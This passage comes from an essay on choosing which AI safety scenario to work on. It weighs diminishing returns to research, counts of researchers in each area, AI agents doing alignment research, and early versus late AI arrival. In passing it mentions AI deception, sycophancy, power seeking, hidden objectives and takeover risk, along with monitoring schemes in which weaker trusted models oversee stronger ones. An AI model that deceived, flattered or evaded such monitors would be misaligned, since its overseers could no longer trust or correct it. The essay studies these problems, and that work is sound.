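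If returns are logarithmic, results should arrive at a steady rate when resources grow exponentially. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that science had produced first-rate discoveries at a roughly constant rate while its resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, though it's unclear how much of that comes from the easy discoveries running out.

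Another study Cotton-Barratt cites, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, is less favourable to B. It found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. AI safety is a young field, and under square-root returns a newcomer should join A. This is weak evidence, because Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting first-rate contributors is a good way to measure progress, but it's the only finding here about fields at a similar stage.

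### When the tenth person adds more than the first

Returns can also increase. The simplest reason is that people are more productive together. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, model a research group in which each member contributes an amount a alone and each pair of members contributes a further b by working together. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so its output is

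aN + bN(N − 1)/2

If each person's own work adds a and each pair of people adds b, the Nth person adds a + b(N − 1), because they form N − 1 new pairs. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the first person adds 1 and the tenth adds 2.8. Eventually the group is too big for everyone to work with everyone else, so it splits into subgroups, and further growth brings less benefit.

To test the model, Kenna and Berche used the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, which graded the research of university groups. They looked for a breakpoint, the group size beyond which quality per head rises more slowly. The breakpoint was about 12 people in applied mathematics, based on 45 groups, and about 25 in physics. They define a group's critical mass as half the breakpoint, which is about 6 people in applied mathematics, 13 in physics and 2 or fewer in pure mathematics, where people often work alone. Compared with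 an extra person in a large group, one in a group below the critical mass adds less, and one in a group between the critical mass and the breakpoint adds more. Computer science, probably the closest of these subjects to technical AI safety, had three candidates for the critical mass (about 6, 16 and 25), perhaps because its subfields work in different ways.

These are correlations, and good groups also attract staff and money. Kenna and Berche argue that if this were the main explanation, quality and size would rise together without a breakpoint, but their argument rules out only a simple version of that explanation. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), which applies the same method to statistics groups, stresses that gains from size slow down at the breakpoint, and that quality doesn't suddenly improve above some minimum size. According to *Academic research groups* (2015), several citation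 analyses also found no evidence of such a minimum.

The measurements also concern individual groups, and a scenario can have many. B's 40 researchers might work in ten teams of four, each below the lowest critical mass for computer science. A newcomer would then probably add more by joining one of these teams than by starting an eleventh alone. Returns could still diminish across the scenario even if they increase within each team, because each additional team has to take on a less promising project.

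Complementary skills can have the same effect on a larger scale. If ten machine learning researchers are studying gradual disempowerment and none of them knows much economics, the first economist may add more than any of them did. Shared tools, such as a good set of tests for deception, make later researchers more productive. The builder may get little done with the tool, so a calculation that leaves out later users will undervalue the builder's work.

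Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, applies the idea to causes that almost nobody works on. He had seen the lack of advocates for problems like the treatment of baitfish as a reason to work on them, but came to see it as a disadvantage too. The first people have to learn everything from scratch, start an organisation whose staff are all beginners with no mentors, and persuade donors to care about something they've never heard of. By contrast, someone who wants to fund a suicide hotline can give money to an existing one. Šimčikas calls this a minor argument against starting new causes, and thinks the value of finding out whether they are promising can outweigh it.

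An S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again, describes this situation. Suppose nobody works on a scenario C, and n researchers there would achieve

V_C(n) = 2n² / (n² + 400)

The most that any number of people could achieve on C is therefore worth 2, on the scale used for A and B. (The numbers are invented, like those for A and B.)

| Person joining C | Value that person adds |
|---|---|
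| 1st | 0.005 |
| 5th | 0.041 |
| 10th | 0.063 |
| 20th | 0.051 |
| 40th | 0.016 |
| 65th | 0.005 |

On C, the tenth person adds almost 13 times as much as the first. Everyone from the second to the 64th adds more than the first, and the 12th adds the most. Under the original logarithmic curves, one more person adds 0.014 in A and 0.036 in B, both more than someone working alone on C would add. A team of 20 would do best on C, where it would achieve 1.0, or 0.05 each, compared with 0.029 each if all 20 joined B.

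A commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* suggested measuring neglectedness by the increase in effort from an investment of a given size, rather than from one more person or dollar. This works well for a funder who can pay for a whole team, but most people can only decide for themselves. Starting C may still be worthwhile for one person if others might follow. Suppose 19 people will otherwise join B but might join C if somebody starts it. Starting C then has a higher expected value than joining B if the chance that they follow is above about 4%. The threshold is low because the gain from getting the whole team onto C is much greater than the loss from working there alone.

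Another commenter placed AI safety as a whole at the flat beginning of the curve, because nobody was building anything resembling dangerous AI. Papers could therefore only inform more papers. That reason no longer applies, since researchers now test existing models for strategic deception and the ability to copy themselves. Work on a particular scenario could still be at that stage if it lacks methods or experienced people.

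### What economists have measured

Economists have studied diminishing returns to research across whole economies. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, asked whether private companies do too much or too little research and development (R&D). In their model, the rate at which researchers produce new designs is proportional to

R^λ × A^φ

where R is research spending and A is the number of designs that already exist. The duplication parameter, λ, is 1 if nobody duplicates anyone else's work, and smaller the more they do. At 0.5, doubling R&D spending produces only 41% more new designs per year. Jones and Williams call this "stepping on toes". It can be accidental, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when companies race for a patent. The other exponent, φ, is positive if past discoveries make new ones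 easier and negative if the good opportunities are running out.

Nobody can observe λ directly, so Jones and Williams inferred it from studies of how productivity growth varies with R&D across industries. In their model, λ equals the rate of return in those studies times R&D's share of output, divided by productivity growth. With cautious figures of 30% for the return and 2.2% for the share, and productivity growth of 1.25% a year, λ is 0.30 × 0.022/0.0125 = 0.53. They take about 0.5 as a plausible lower bound. Samuel Kortum had earlier estimated about 0.2, but they give that estimate less weight because it comes from a somewhat different framework and from patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century.

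If λ were the exponent for A and B, these two estimates would lead to opposite choices. A would be favored by at least 1.26 to 1 with λ at 0.5 or above, and B by 1.6 to 1 with λ at 0.2. Even substantial duplication doesn't mean that a field has too many people. In one typical version of the model with λ at 0.5, companies spend 6.6% of output on R&D, but the best level for society is 11.1%, mainly because inventors receive only part of the benefit they create.

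*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, and tracks both over time for various industries, products and firms. Research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. In the best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes, on average, less than an eighteenth as much to the pace of progress.

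This result depends on counting every doubling as the same amount of progress, although later doublings add far more transistors. With AI risk, each successive halving removes less risk than the one before. Cutting the probability of a catastrophe from 20% to 10% and then from 10% to 5% halves it each time, but the second cut prevents only half as much expected harm. Researchers would therefore face diminishing returns even if they could keep halving the risk with the same effort.

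Duplication and ideas getting harder to find are easy to confuse, since both mean less progress per researcher. Suppose 400 people work on a problem for one year, while 40 people work on an identical problem for ten. Both groups put in 400 researcher-years and may use up similar numbers of easy ideas, but the 400 are more likely to duplicate each other's work because they can't wait to see what the others find. Better coordination would reduce duplication but wouldn't bring back the easy ideas. An estimate of λ applies to people working at the same time. The chip figure compares different decades, so it doesn't show what doubling the number of researchers today would achieve.

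The growth rates that Jones and Williams use allow a rough estimate of both effects together. US industry's R&D spending grew by 3.47% a year and productivity by 1.25%. If R&D caused all the productivity growth, 1% more R&D eventually led to about 0.36% more productivity (1.25/3.47). With an exponent of 0.36, B would beat A by only 9%, which is far too little to matter given how uncertain the estimate is.

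None of these estimates comes from AI safety, where extra researchers could add more or less than the estimates imply. Four hundred people can keep a list of who is working on what, but all the researchers in an economy can't. The four hundred also compete for credit but not for patents. This suggests less duplication and a higher λ. But people in a small field who read the same papers may keep having the same ideas. A single scenario also has a narrower range of problems than an economy, which can move into new industries when old ones run out of easy improvements. The scenario's easy ideas may therefore run out sooner, unless new AI systems keep giving researchers new things to study.

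The economic estimates also come from gradual growth over decades, while A and B differ tenfold in headcount at the same moment. The estimates are too uncertain to show which side of 0.40 a particular scenario falls on. Newcomers may learn more by asking people who already work on the scenario what they would do with twice as many colleagues. A long list of good projects that nobody has time for would suggest that returns are still close to linear, while a shortage of supervisors or computing power would suggest that returns have fallen well below linear.

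## How to count the people already working on a scenario

Unless returns are linear, a newcomer choosing between two scenarios needs to know how many people already work on each. In the examples so far, 400 people worked on A and 40 on B. Nobody seems to publish such figures for real scenarios, so a newcomer has to estimate them from counts of the whole field.

A counting error matters only if it affects one scenario proportionally more than the other. If the true figures were 800 and 80, a newcomer would add half as much in either scenario, but B would still lead by 2.5 to 1. However, B is the better choice only while it has less than a quarter as many researchers as A, or fewer than 100 against A's 400, so missing 60 of B's researchers would be enough to erase its lead.

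### What the field counts show

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025) is the most detailed recent count. McAleese listed the organisations he knew of, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output, and made an intuitive guess at how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each had working on safety. Two half-time researchers make one FTE. He estimated about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from his 2022 estimates of 300 and 100.

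McAleese also fitted trends to the data, which show technical FTEs growing by 21% a year and non-technical ones by about 30%. These rates are rough because he assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the start. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as having 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010. His model gives about 50 FTEs for 2015, but a commenter who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Overestimating the early years makes growth look slower than it was.

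Another commenter noticed that McAleese kept revising past years upwards. His 2022 estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 was below 50, and his 2025 estimate for the same year was above 100. This would happen if he tends to discover people only after they have worked in the field for years. Based on the past revisions, the commenter thought the current count could be 50 to 100% too low, which would mean about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations this time, and that assuming constant staff had inflated the early years. Only the first reason suggests that he is still missing people, so the commenter's estimate is probably too high.

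*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* misses some organisations. When readers on the EA Forum suggested more, the author replied that he had never come across them. Such gaps are probably larger in fields far from his own network, so the count could easily miss more people working on a scenario that attracts economists and political scientists than on one that attracts machine learning researchers.

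Counts can also be too high. A commenter on the previous count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), thought it had nearly twice as many non-technical researchers as it should, partly because it included staff of a think tank that doesn't focus on AI safety.

No comparable count of the whole field seems to have come out in 2026. If technical FTEs kept growing by 21%, there would have been about 730 by September. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety at AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

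McAleese's table puts each organisation in a category. Adding up the rows for the 67 technical organisations still active in 2025 gives these totals:

| Category | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 190 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can do and tend to do) | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
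| AI security | 21 |
| Control (using AI safely even if it works against its operators) | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment (how several AI systems behave together) | 11 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents) | 8 |
| Everything else | 30 |

Interpretability has 11 times as many people as multi-agent alignment and 15 times as many as agent foundations. Agent foundations would have 18 people if the table included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which it lists as closed for technical research since 2024. The ratios are approximate because the table puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability and all 30 of Google DeepMind's count as miscellaneous.

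### From methods to scenarios

Almost none of these categories is a scenario. The closest is "lock-in risk research", with two people. Most of the others describe research methods, and the same method can help with several scenarios. Evaluations, for example, can test whether a model deceives its developers, which matters for takeover, or whether it could help someone make a weapon, which matters for misuse. Nearly a third of the FTEs are in the miscellaneous category, which doesn't identify a method or a scenario.

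A second survey, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, sorts technical work into about 70 research agendas. According to its *Methodology*, an agenda links papers and organisations in a "messy many-to-many relation", and the same person can appear under several, so adding up the agendas would count some people more than once. The survey also leaves out misuse and policy, so it's little help in counting people who work on a scenario like a permanent dictatorship.

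The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety counts more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" on a single agenda, iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs. That is nearly as many as McAleese counts in all of technical AI safety. The two surveys differ mostly in whom they count as a safety researcher. The Shallow Review's figure includes the teams at most AI companies that turn a raw model into a well-behaved product, while McAleese counts only 90 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. If 500 such people worked on A in addition to its 400, one more researcher would add more value on B until B had 225 researchers.

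Even with an agreed figure for an agenda, someone still has to divide it between scenarios. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an agenda that applies simple interpretability tools to concrete safety problems, without trying to explain everything a model does. It estimates 30 to 60 FTEs, so take 45. It lists three outputs:

- a paper about the general approach, with 8 authors
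- a paper on finding hidden objectives in language models, with 35 authors, which bears on takeover
- a paper that presents a form of interpretability as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, with 5 authors

Here is how the 45 FTEs divide under four rules. The second and third rules count half of the general paper toward each scenario.

| Rule | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
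| Count everyone in full for both | 45 | 45 |
| Divide by number of papers | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Divide by number of authors | 37 | 8 |
| Go by the agenda's stated aims, such as detecting hidden goals | 45 | 0 |

If 40 other people worked on gradual disempowerment, the total would be 40 without this agenda's 45 people and 85 with all of them. Counting everyone on a second agenda of the same size would raise it to 130.

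How to count people depends on whether their results are useful for more than one scenario. People who build a tool that works equally well against two scenarios should count in full for both, because using it against one leaves it just as useful against the other. The totals for all scenarios will then add up to more than the number of people in the field, which is fine as long as nobody treats that sum as the size of the field. Someone who splits their week between two projects with nothing in common, spending three days on hidden objectives and two on gradual disempowerment, should count as 0.6 of a person for the first and 0.4 for the second.

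The same applies to the newcomer's own work. In the example, a newcomer adds 0.0144 in A or 0.0361 in B. A newcomer whose tool helped each scenario as much as a specialist's work would add both amounts, or about 0.05, which is more than by specialising in either.

### Whom to count

In borderline cases, it helps to ask whether a person's work would make the newcomer's likely projects redundant, regardless of that person's motives or job title. For example, a company engineer who trains a chatbot to stop flattering its users counts if the newcomer wants to work on flattery, even if the engineer only wants to improve the product, but not if the newcomer wants to study how governments could stop needing their citizens.

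Company staff are hard to count because many of them work on safety only part of the time. McAleese includes teams that work on it full time, and estimates their size partly from their companies' research agendas and publications. One commenter was surprised by how few people he had found at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese conceded that many staff might sometimes work on safety, and that including them could significantly increase the total. If 300 employees spend a fifth of their time on B's problems, they add 60 FTEs, enough to take B from 40 to 100. Publications aren't a reliable substitute for a headcount. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, which tries to measure the safety share of companies' research, warns that what it measures may have little to do with what people want to know.

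Academics in neighbouring fields could change the count even more. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay from 2020, estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. The share of their work that helps with controlling very advanced AI is

C × CS × SL + S × SL

where C is the share of AI research on capabilities, S is the share on short-term safety, CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps in the long term.

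Even a small percentage of academics can be a lot of people. With invented values of 90% for C, 3% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.75%, or 675 of 90,000 academics. The essay assumes that adjacent work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem. That leaves the equivalent of 135 dedicated researchers, somewhat more than the 110 or so whose work appeared in a review of AI safety research in 2019.

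Several commenters accepted that the work overlaps but thought 80% was too small a discount. One argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else seldom solve its core problems. This commenter credited dedicated researchers with about 70% of the value of all the work. Another wrote that it would be strange to call animal welfare crowded because so many academics study animals. The essay's examples also suggest a steep discount. It lists nine relevant ideas from academia over about two decades, and two from dedicated researchers in 2019 alone that the author considers more significant. But the nine are a poor sample, because the author had happened across them.

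A third commenter could imagine relevant work being only 10% less useful when done without AI risk in mind, but wouldn't have been surprised by 98%. If 400 academics do work adjacent to B, they could count as anywhere from 8 to 360 extra FTEs. B keeps its advantage only if the discount is more than 85%. A newcomer can narrow the range by reading the most relevant adjacent papers and checking how many of B's open questions they answer. As with ageing research, adjacent work that has already lowered B's tractability score shouldn't also raise its headcount.

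One reply to the essay pointed out that most problems get some help from neighbouring fields, so this help changes a ranking only if some problems get more of it than others. If adjacent work increases the headcounts of both scenarios by the same percentage, B's lead is unaffected. But the amount of help may well differ between scenarios. Economists have long studied what automation does to workers, which may help with gradual disempowerment, while computer scientists are more likely to help with takeover.

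A newcomer who needs three years of training also has to consider how many people will be in the field by then. At 21% growth a year, B's 40 researchers become 71 in three years and pass 100 in the fifth. If A grows at the same rate, B keeps its 2.5-to-1 lead, although after three years one more person adds 44% less in both than they would now. B loses its lead only if it grows faster than A. If B grew by 50% a year and A by 21%, this would take a little over four years. A newcomer might get some warning of this by asking training programmes what their current participants plan to work on.

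The count can also include people who start after the newcomer, because they might have done the same projects in time to be useful. In that case, the newcomer would only get the results sooner. How many of these people to include depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives.

### AI systems as colleagues

AI systems now do some safety research, and they can use up the easy projects just as human colleagues can. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests how well they do this research on ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

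For each kind, five AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agent shared the results with the other four. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method had closed. It was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. The program disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

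For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, in 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

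The comparison is unfair to the humans, who couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat it as a direct comparison. Their main caveat is that the results cover only problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not extend to open-ended research whose quality is hard to judge. (The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.)

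Most of the experiments used small models. In an early trial on a much stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

How to count AI agents depends on how their work combines with human work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two possibilities. In the additive model, humans and AI each do part of the research that is needed. In the multiplicative model, humans direct and judge the work of AI systems, so the AI makes each human more productive.

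Additive AI labour crowds a scenario just as extra people do. If AI does the work of M researchers on B alongside n humans, one more human adds 1/((n + M) × ln 2). With 40 humans and an M of 60, that's 0.0144, the same as in A, so B loses its advantage. This could happen quickly and cheaply. If an agent running for 2,000 hours a year could replace one researcher on B, 60 agents would cost about $480,000 a year at $4 an hour, plus the chips for their experiments.

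In the multiplicative model, suppose AI makes everyone on B m times as productive. The total value is then

V_B = log₂(m × n) = log₂(m) + log₂(n)

The first term doesn't depend on the number of humans, so one more human still adds 0.0361, whatever m is. The newcomer gets more done, but so does everyone else, and the two effects cancel exactly under logarithmic returns. In this case the headcount should include only humans. The effects don't cancel under other returns curves. With square-root returns, for example, making everyone four times as productive would double what a newcomer adds.

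Chen and colleagues have evidence for both models. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. So the agents seem to replace human researchers in finding training methods. But they need good tests. When they optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues envisage people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining the most promising ones. A researcher who builds a good test for a new kind of misbehaviour would therefore make the agents more useful, but one who proposes another training method against sycophancy would compete with them.

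The additive model leads to crowding only if returns diminish. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study of research agents, that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. If they are right, agents could take on many projects before a newcomer ran short of good ones. This is their opinion, and building such agents may bias it, but they also see a lot of research proposals.

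People disagree about how long human direction will stay valuable. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that, in the multiplicative model, expertise people build now could be worth ten times as much later, when they use it to direct AI. A commenter on the essay doubted that expert supervision would be the bottleneck for long, and recommended working on ways to oversee AI researchers safely or on problems that AI will be slow to speed up, such as conceptual questions and policy.

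AI labour is therefore likely to crowd some scenarios much sooner than others. *Can we safely automate alignment research* predicts that automated researchers will be able to do a huge amount of empirical work, such as testing ways to detect scheming. Much of that work is relevant to takeover, and benchmarks for deception and power seeking already exist. Gradual disempowerment involves whole economies and governments, and it's much harder to devise a test of these that an agent can run in half an hour. If AI did the work of 400 people on A and none on B, a newcomer would add only 0.0072 in A, and B's lead would double to 5 to 1.

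## Short and long AI timelines as a test case

In the AI safety dispute over timelines, or how long it will be before AI transforms the world, people already use neglectedness as an argument for focusing on a particular scenario. AI arriving in two years and AI arriving in ten are different scenarios, because a project that takes eight years to produce results is useless in the first. Some researchers think most people should prepare for early AI even if late AI is more likely, partly because the world will have done so little safety work if AI arrives early.

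### The case for preparing for early AI

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put the argument into a formula. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the five decades after that. Under logarithmic returns, the value of a little more work on either scenario is proportional to

p × n / r

where p is the scenario's probability, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work that people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. Early AI leaves less time for work, so r is smaller. It also makes n larger, because it's easier to guess what will be useful in the near future.

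He asked a few colleagues for the inputs. Their median guesses were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and that late AI would get 10 times as much work in total. Since 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, work on early AI was about three times as valuable by these estimates. But the guesses for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 would have made work on late AI more valuable.

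Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to all past work on a scenario keeps its total 1% higher from then on. The deadline then no longer matters, and past work replaces r in the formula. His colleagues' median guess was that late AI had so far received three times as much work. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late AI was worth about 1.5 times as much. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

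The probabilities are a decade old, and AI arriving early no longer looks very unlikely. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI. He defines this as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Another argument for prioritizing scenarios where AI comes early is that a takeover is more likely in them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, explains that the most promising safeguards use weaker, trusted AI models to monitor and train stronger ones. These safeguards work less well if capabilities rise quickly, which is more likely if AI comes early. But the note adds that later AI could be riskier in another way, because current models pick up a good understanding of human values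 from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not.

An extra researcher doesn't always reduce risk more in the scenario where risk is higher. According to Delaney's *What timelines to act on*, someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall should expect most of the danger to come from unusually early AI, while someone who thinks it's very likely may prefer to work on late AI, where success is at least possible. If the chance of takeover, q, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as people do more work, a small amount of extra work reduces it by an amount proportional to q(1 − q). If q is 20% with early AI and 5% with late AI, extra work reduces it about 3.4 times as much with early AI. If q is 95% with early AI and 50% with late AI, extra work reduces it about five times as much with late AI.

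### Three dates

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development:

- By the end of 2027, an American company that already leads the field very likely gets there first. Progress is fast enough that one company or government could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Few industries have adopted AI, and there are no binding international agreements. AI safety organisations have plenty of money but no time to spend most of it.
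- By the end of 2035, the United States probably still leads, but China might. Governments and companies have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level, and progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 case.
- By the end of 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had 20 more years to understand the problem, and may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour during the transition.

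The note separates the probability of each date from leverage, the expected difference a given effort makes if that date is correct. Choosing which date to prepare for requires multiplying the two. If an effort had three times as much leverage in 2027 as in 2035, but 2035 were four times as likely, preparing for 2035 would be better. MacAskill and Taylor estimate only leverage, so readers also need a forecast to decide which date to prepare for.

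They also distinguish between preventing a takeover and improving a future in which no takeover happens. Suppose some work raises the chance of avoiding takeover from P to P′, and the value of a future without takeover from K to K′. The total gain is

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

The first term is the gain from preventing takeover, which depends on how good the future would be without it. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth more if people would go on to build a good society than if a dictator would take charge. The second term depends on how likely people are to avoid takeover. The authors think this chance is higher on longer timelines, and they can't tell whether K would be easier or harder to improve on them, so they tentatively recommend that people working on the second term focus on long timelines, such as 2045.

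### Where the 30–50% comes from

For takeover work, the note's main estimate is that a future without takeover is worth about 30–50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. Each author guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. (Each probability assumes that there has been no takeover and that the rows above it have gone well.)

| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
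|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The ratios are 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill, hence "30–50%".

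All of these inputs are judgements. Taylor, for example, guesses an 85% chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does, and a 10% chance that China gains one, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. The combined risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves her 76%. She calls her numbers for the other three rows "illegible guesses".

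Most of the 30–50% comes from the two rows about values and reflection, which are also the hardest to check. With only the first two rows, 2035 would be ahead by 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. The note names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that makes short timelines worse, but the row for it contributes only 5–8%. (Less extreme concentration also lowers the row about values.)

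For 2045, the note gives products of 0.14 and 0.043, and concludes that 2035 is worth 58–93% more than 2045. The 93% seems to be a mistake, since Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, which would make the figure 75%. The value for 2045 is lower mostly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, are expected to have more influence by then.

MacAskill and Taylor call this a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the most valuable date. They consider the numbers less important than the conceptual point that reducing takeover risk is worth more when the future it protects is better. That point holds even if the numbers are wrong.

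### How much more risk reduction early AI would need

If 2035 is worth 30–50% more, work on 2027 has to reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more to have the same leverage. For example, a researcher who could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition, and so should focus on shorter timelines. They advise funders, however, to focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI arrives early, the shortage is of skilled people, and it's hard to find projects that could put tens of billions of dollars to good use before the end of 2027. By 2035, a funder could have built up organisations gradually, and might be able to hire as many AI researchers as the money allowed.

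The note doesn't estimate how much risk anyone could reduce in either year, so whether direct workers meet the condition is also a judgement, but the field's growth gives a rough check. The note mentions annual growth of 10–25% for the effective altruism community. A footnote in the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, traces this to Benjamin Todd's estimates that the number of people grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020 and that committed money, excluding funds from the collapsed exchange FTX, grew by 24% a year from 2015 to 2021. If the total safety work ever done grows at 10–25% a year, it will be 2.1 to 6 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. Under logarithmic returns, an extra year of work would then reduce risk 2.1 to 6 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case, which is more than enough to meet the condition.

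That check treats every year of safety work as equally useful no matter when AI arrives. But if most of today's researchers are preparing specifically for AI arriving in 2027, nearly all their work counts toward the total for 2027, and much less of it counts toward the total for 2035.

### Neglected by the world, crowded today

If AI comes early, governments, companies and future researchers won't have had time to do much about it, so in that sense the world neglects this scenario. The scenario can still be crowded if today's safety researchers are all preparing for it. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true.

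Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in ten, a catastrophe would be equally bad in both cases, and returns to safety work are logarithmic. There are 100 safety researchers, their number stays the same, and nobody else does any relevant work. Ninety of them prepare for early AI. The other ten do groundwork for late AI, such as founding a research field, which takes eight years to produce results and so has to begin now. Nobody does ordinary research for late AI yet, because all 100 can turn to it if AI has not arrived after two years.

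| Kind of work | Researchers today | Researcher-years in time to help | Value of one more researcher-year now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research for early AI | 90 | 180 | 0.0056 |
| Research for late AI | 0 | 800 | 0.0013 |
| Groundwork for late AI | 10 | 20 | 0.0100 |

The values in the last column are 1/180, 1/800 and 0.2/20. The 0.2 reflects the assumption that groundwork is a fifth as tractable as research. The unit is a year of work rather than a whole career because a newcomer who prepares for early AI can switch after two years.

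The first two rows show the usual argument for working on early AI. An extra year spent preparing for early AI adds 4.4 times as much as an extra year of research for late AI, even though 90 people are preparing for early AI and nobody is doing research for late AI. Today's headcount is misleading here because it leaves out the 800 researcher-years still to come. But nobody can make up for missing groundwork later, so today's headcount is the right measure for groundwork, and an extra year of it adds 1.8 times as much as an extra year spent on early AI.

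Now suppose 40 researchers prepare for early AI and 60 do groundwork, while the rest of the world does as little as before. An extra year of work then adds 0.0125 if spent on early AI and only 0.0017 if spent on groundwork, so a newcomer should prepare for early AI. The newcomer's best choice therefore depends on how today's researchers divide themselves between the two.

The best split is 83 on early AI and 17 on groundwork. Preparing mostly for early AI is therefore reasonable here, and 90 people is only slightly too many. The forecast matters as well. If early AI had a 20% chance instead of 50%, the best split would be 56 to 44. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years, while Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher commenting on *Broad Timelines*, puts the full automation of AI research and development in that time at 50%. (The two forecasts aren't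 quite about the same event.)

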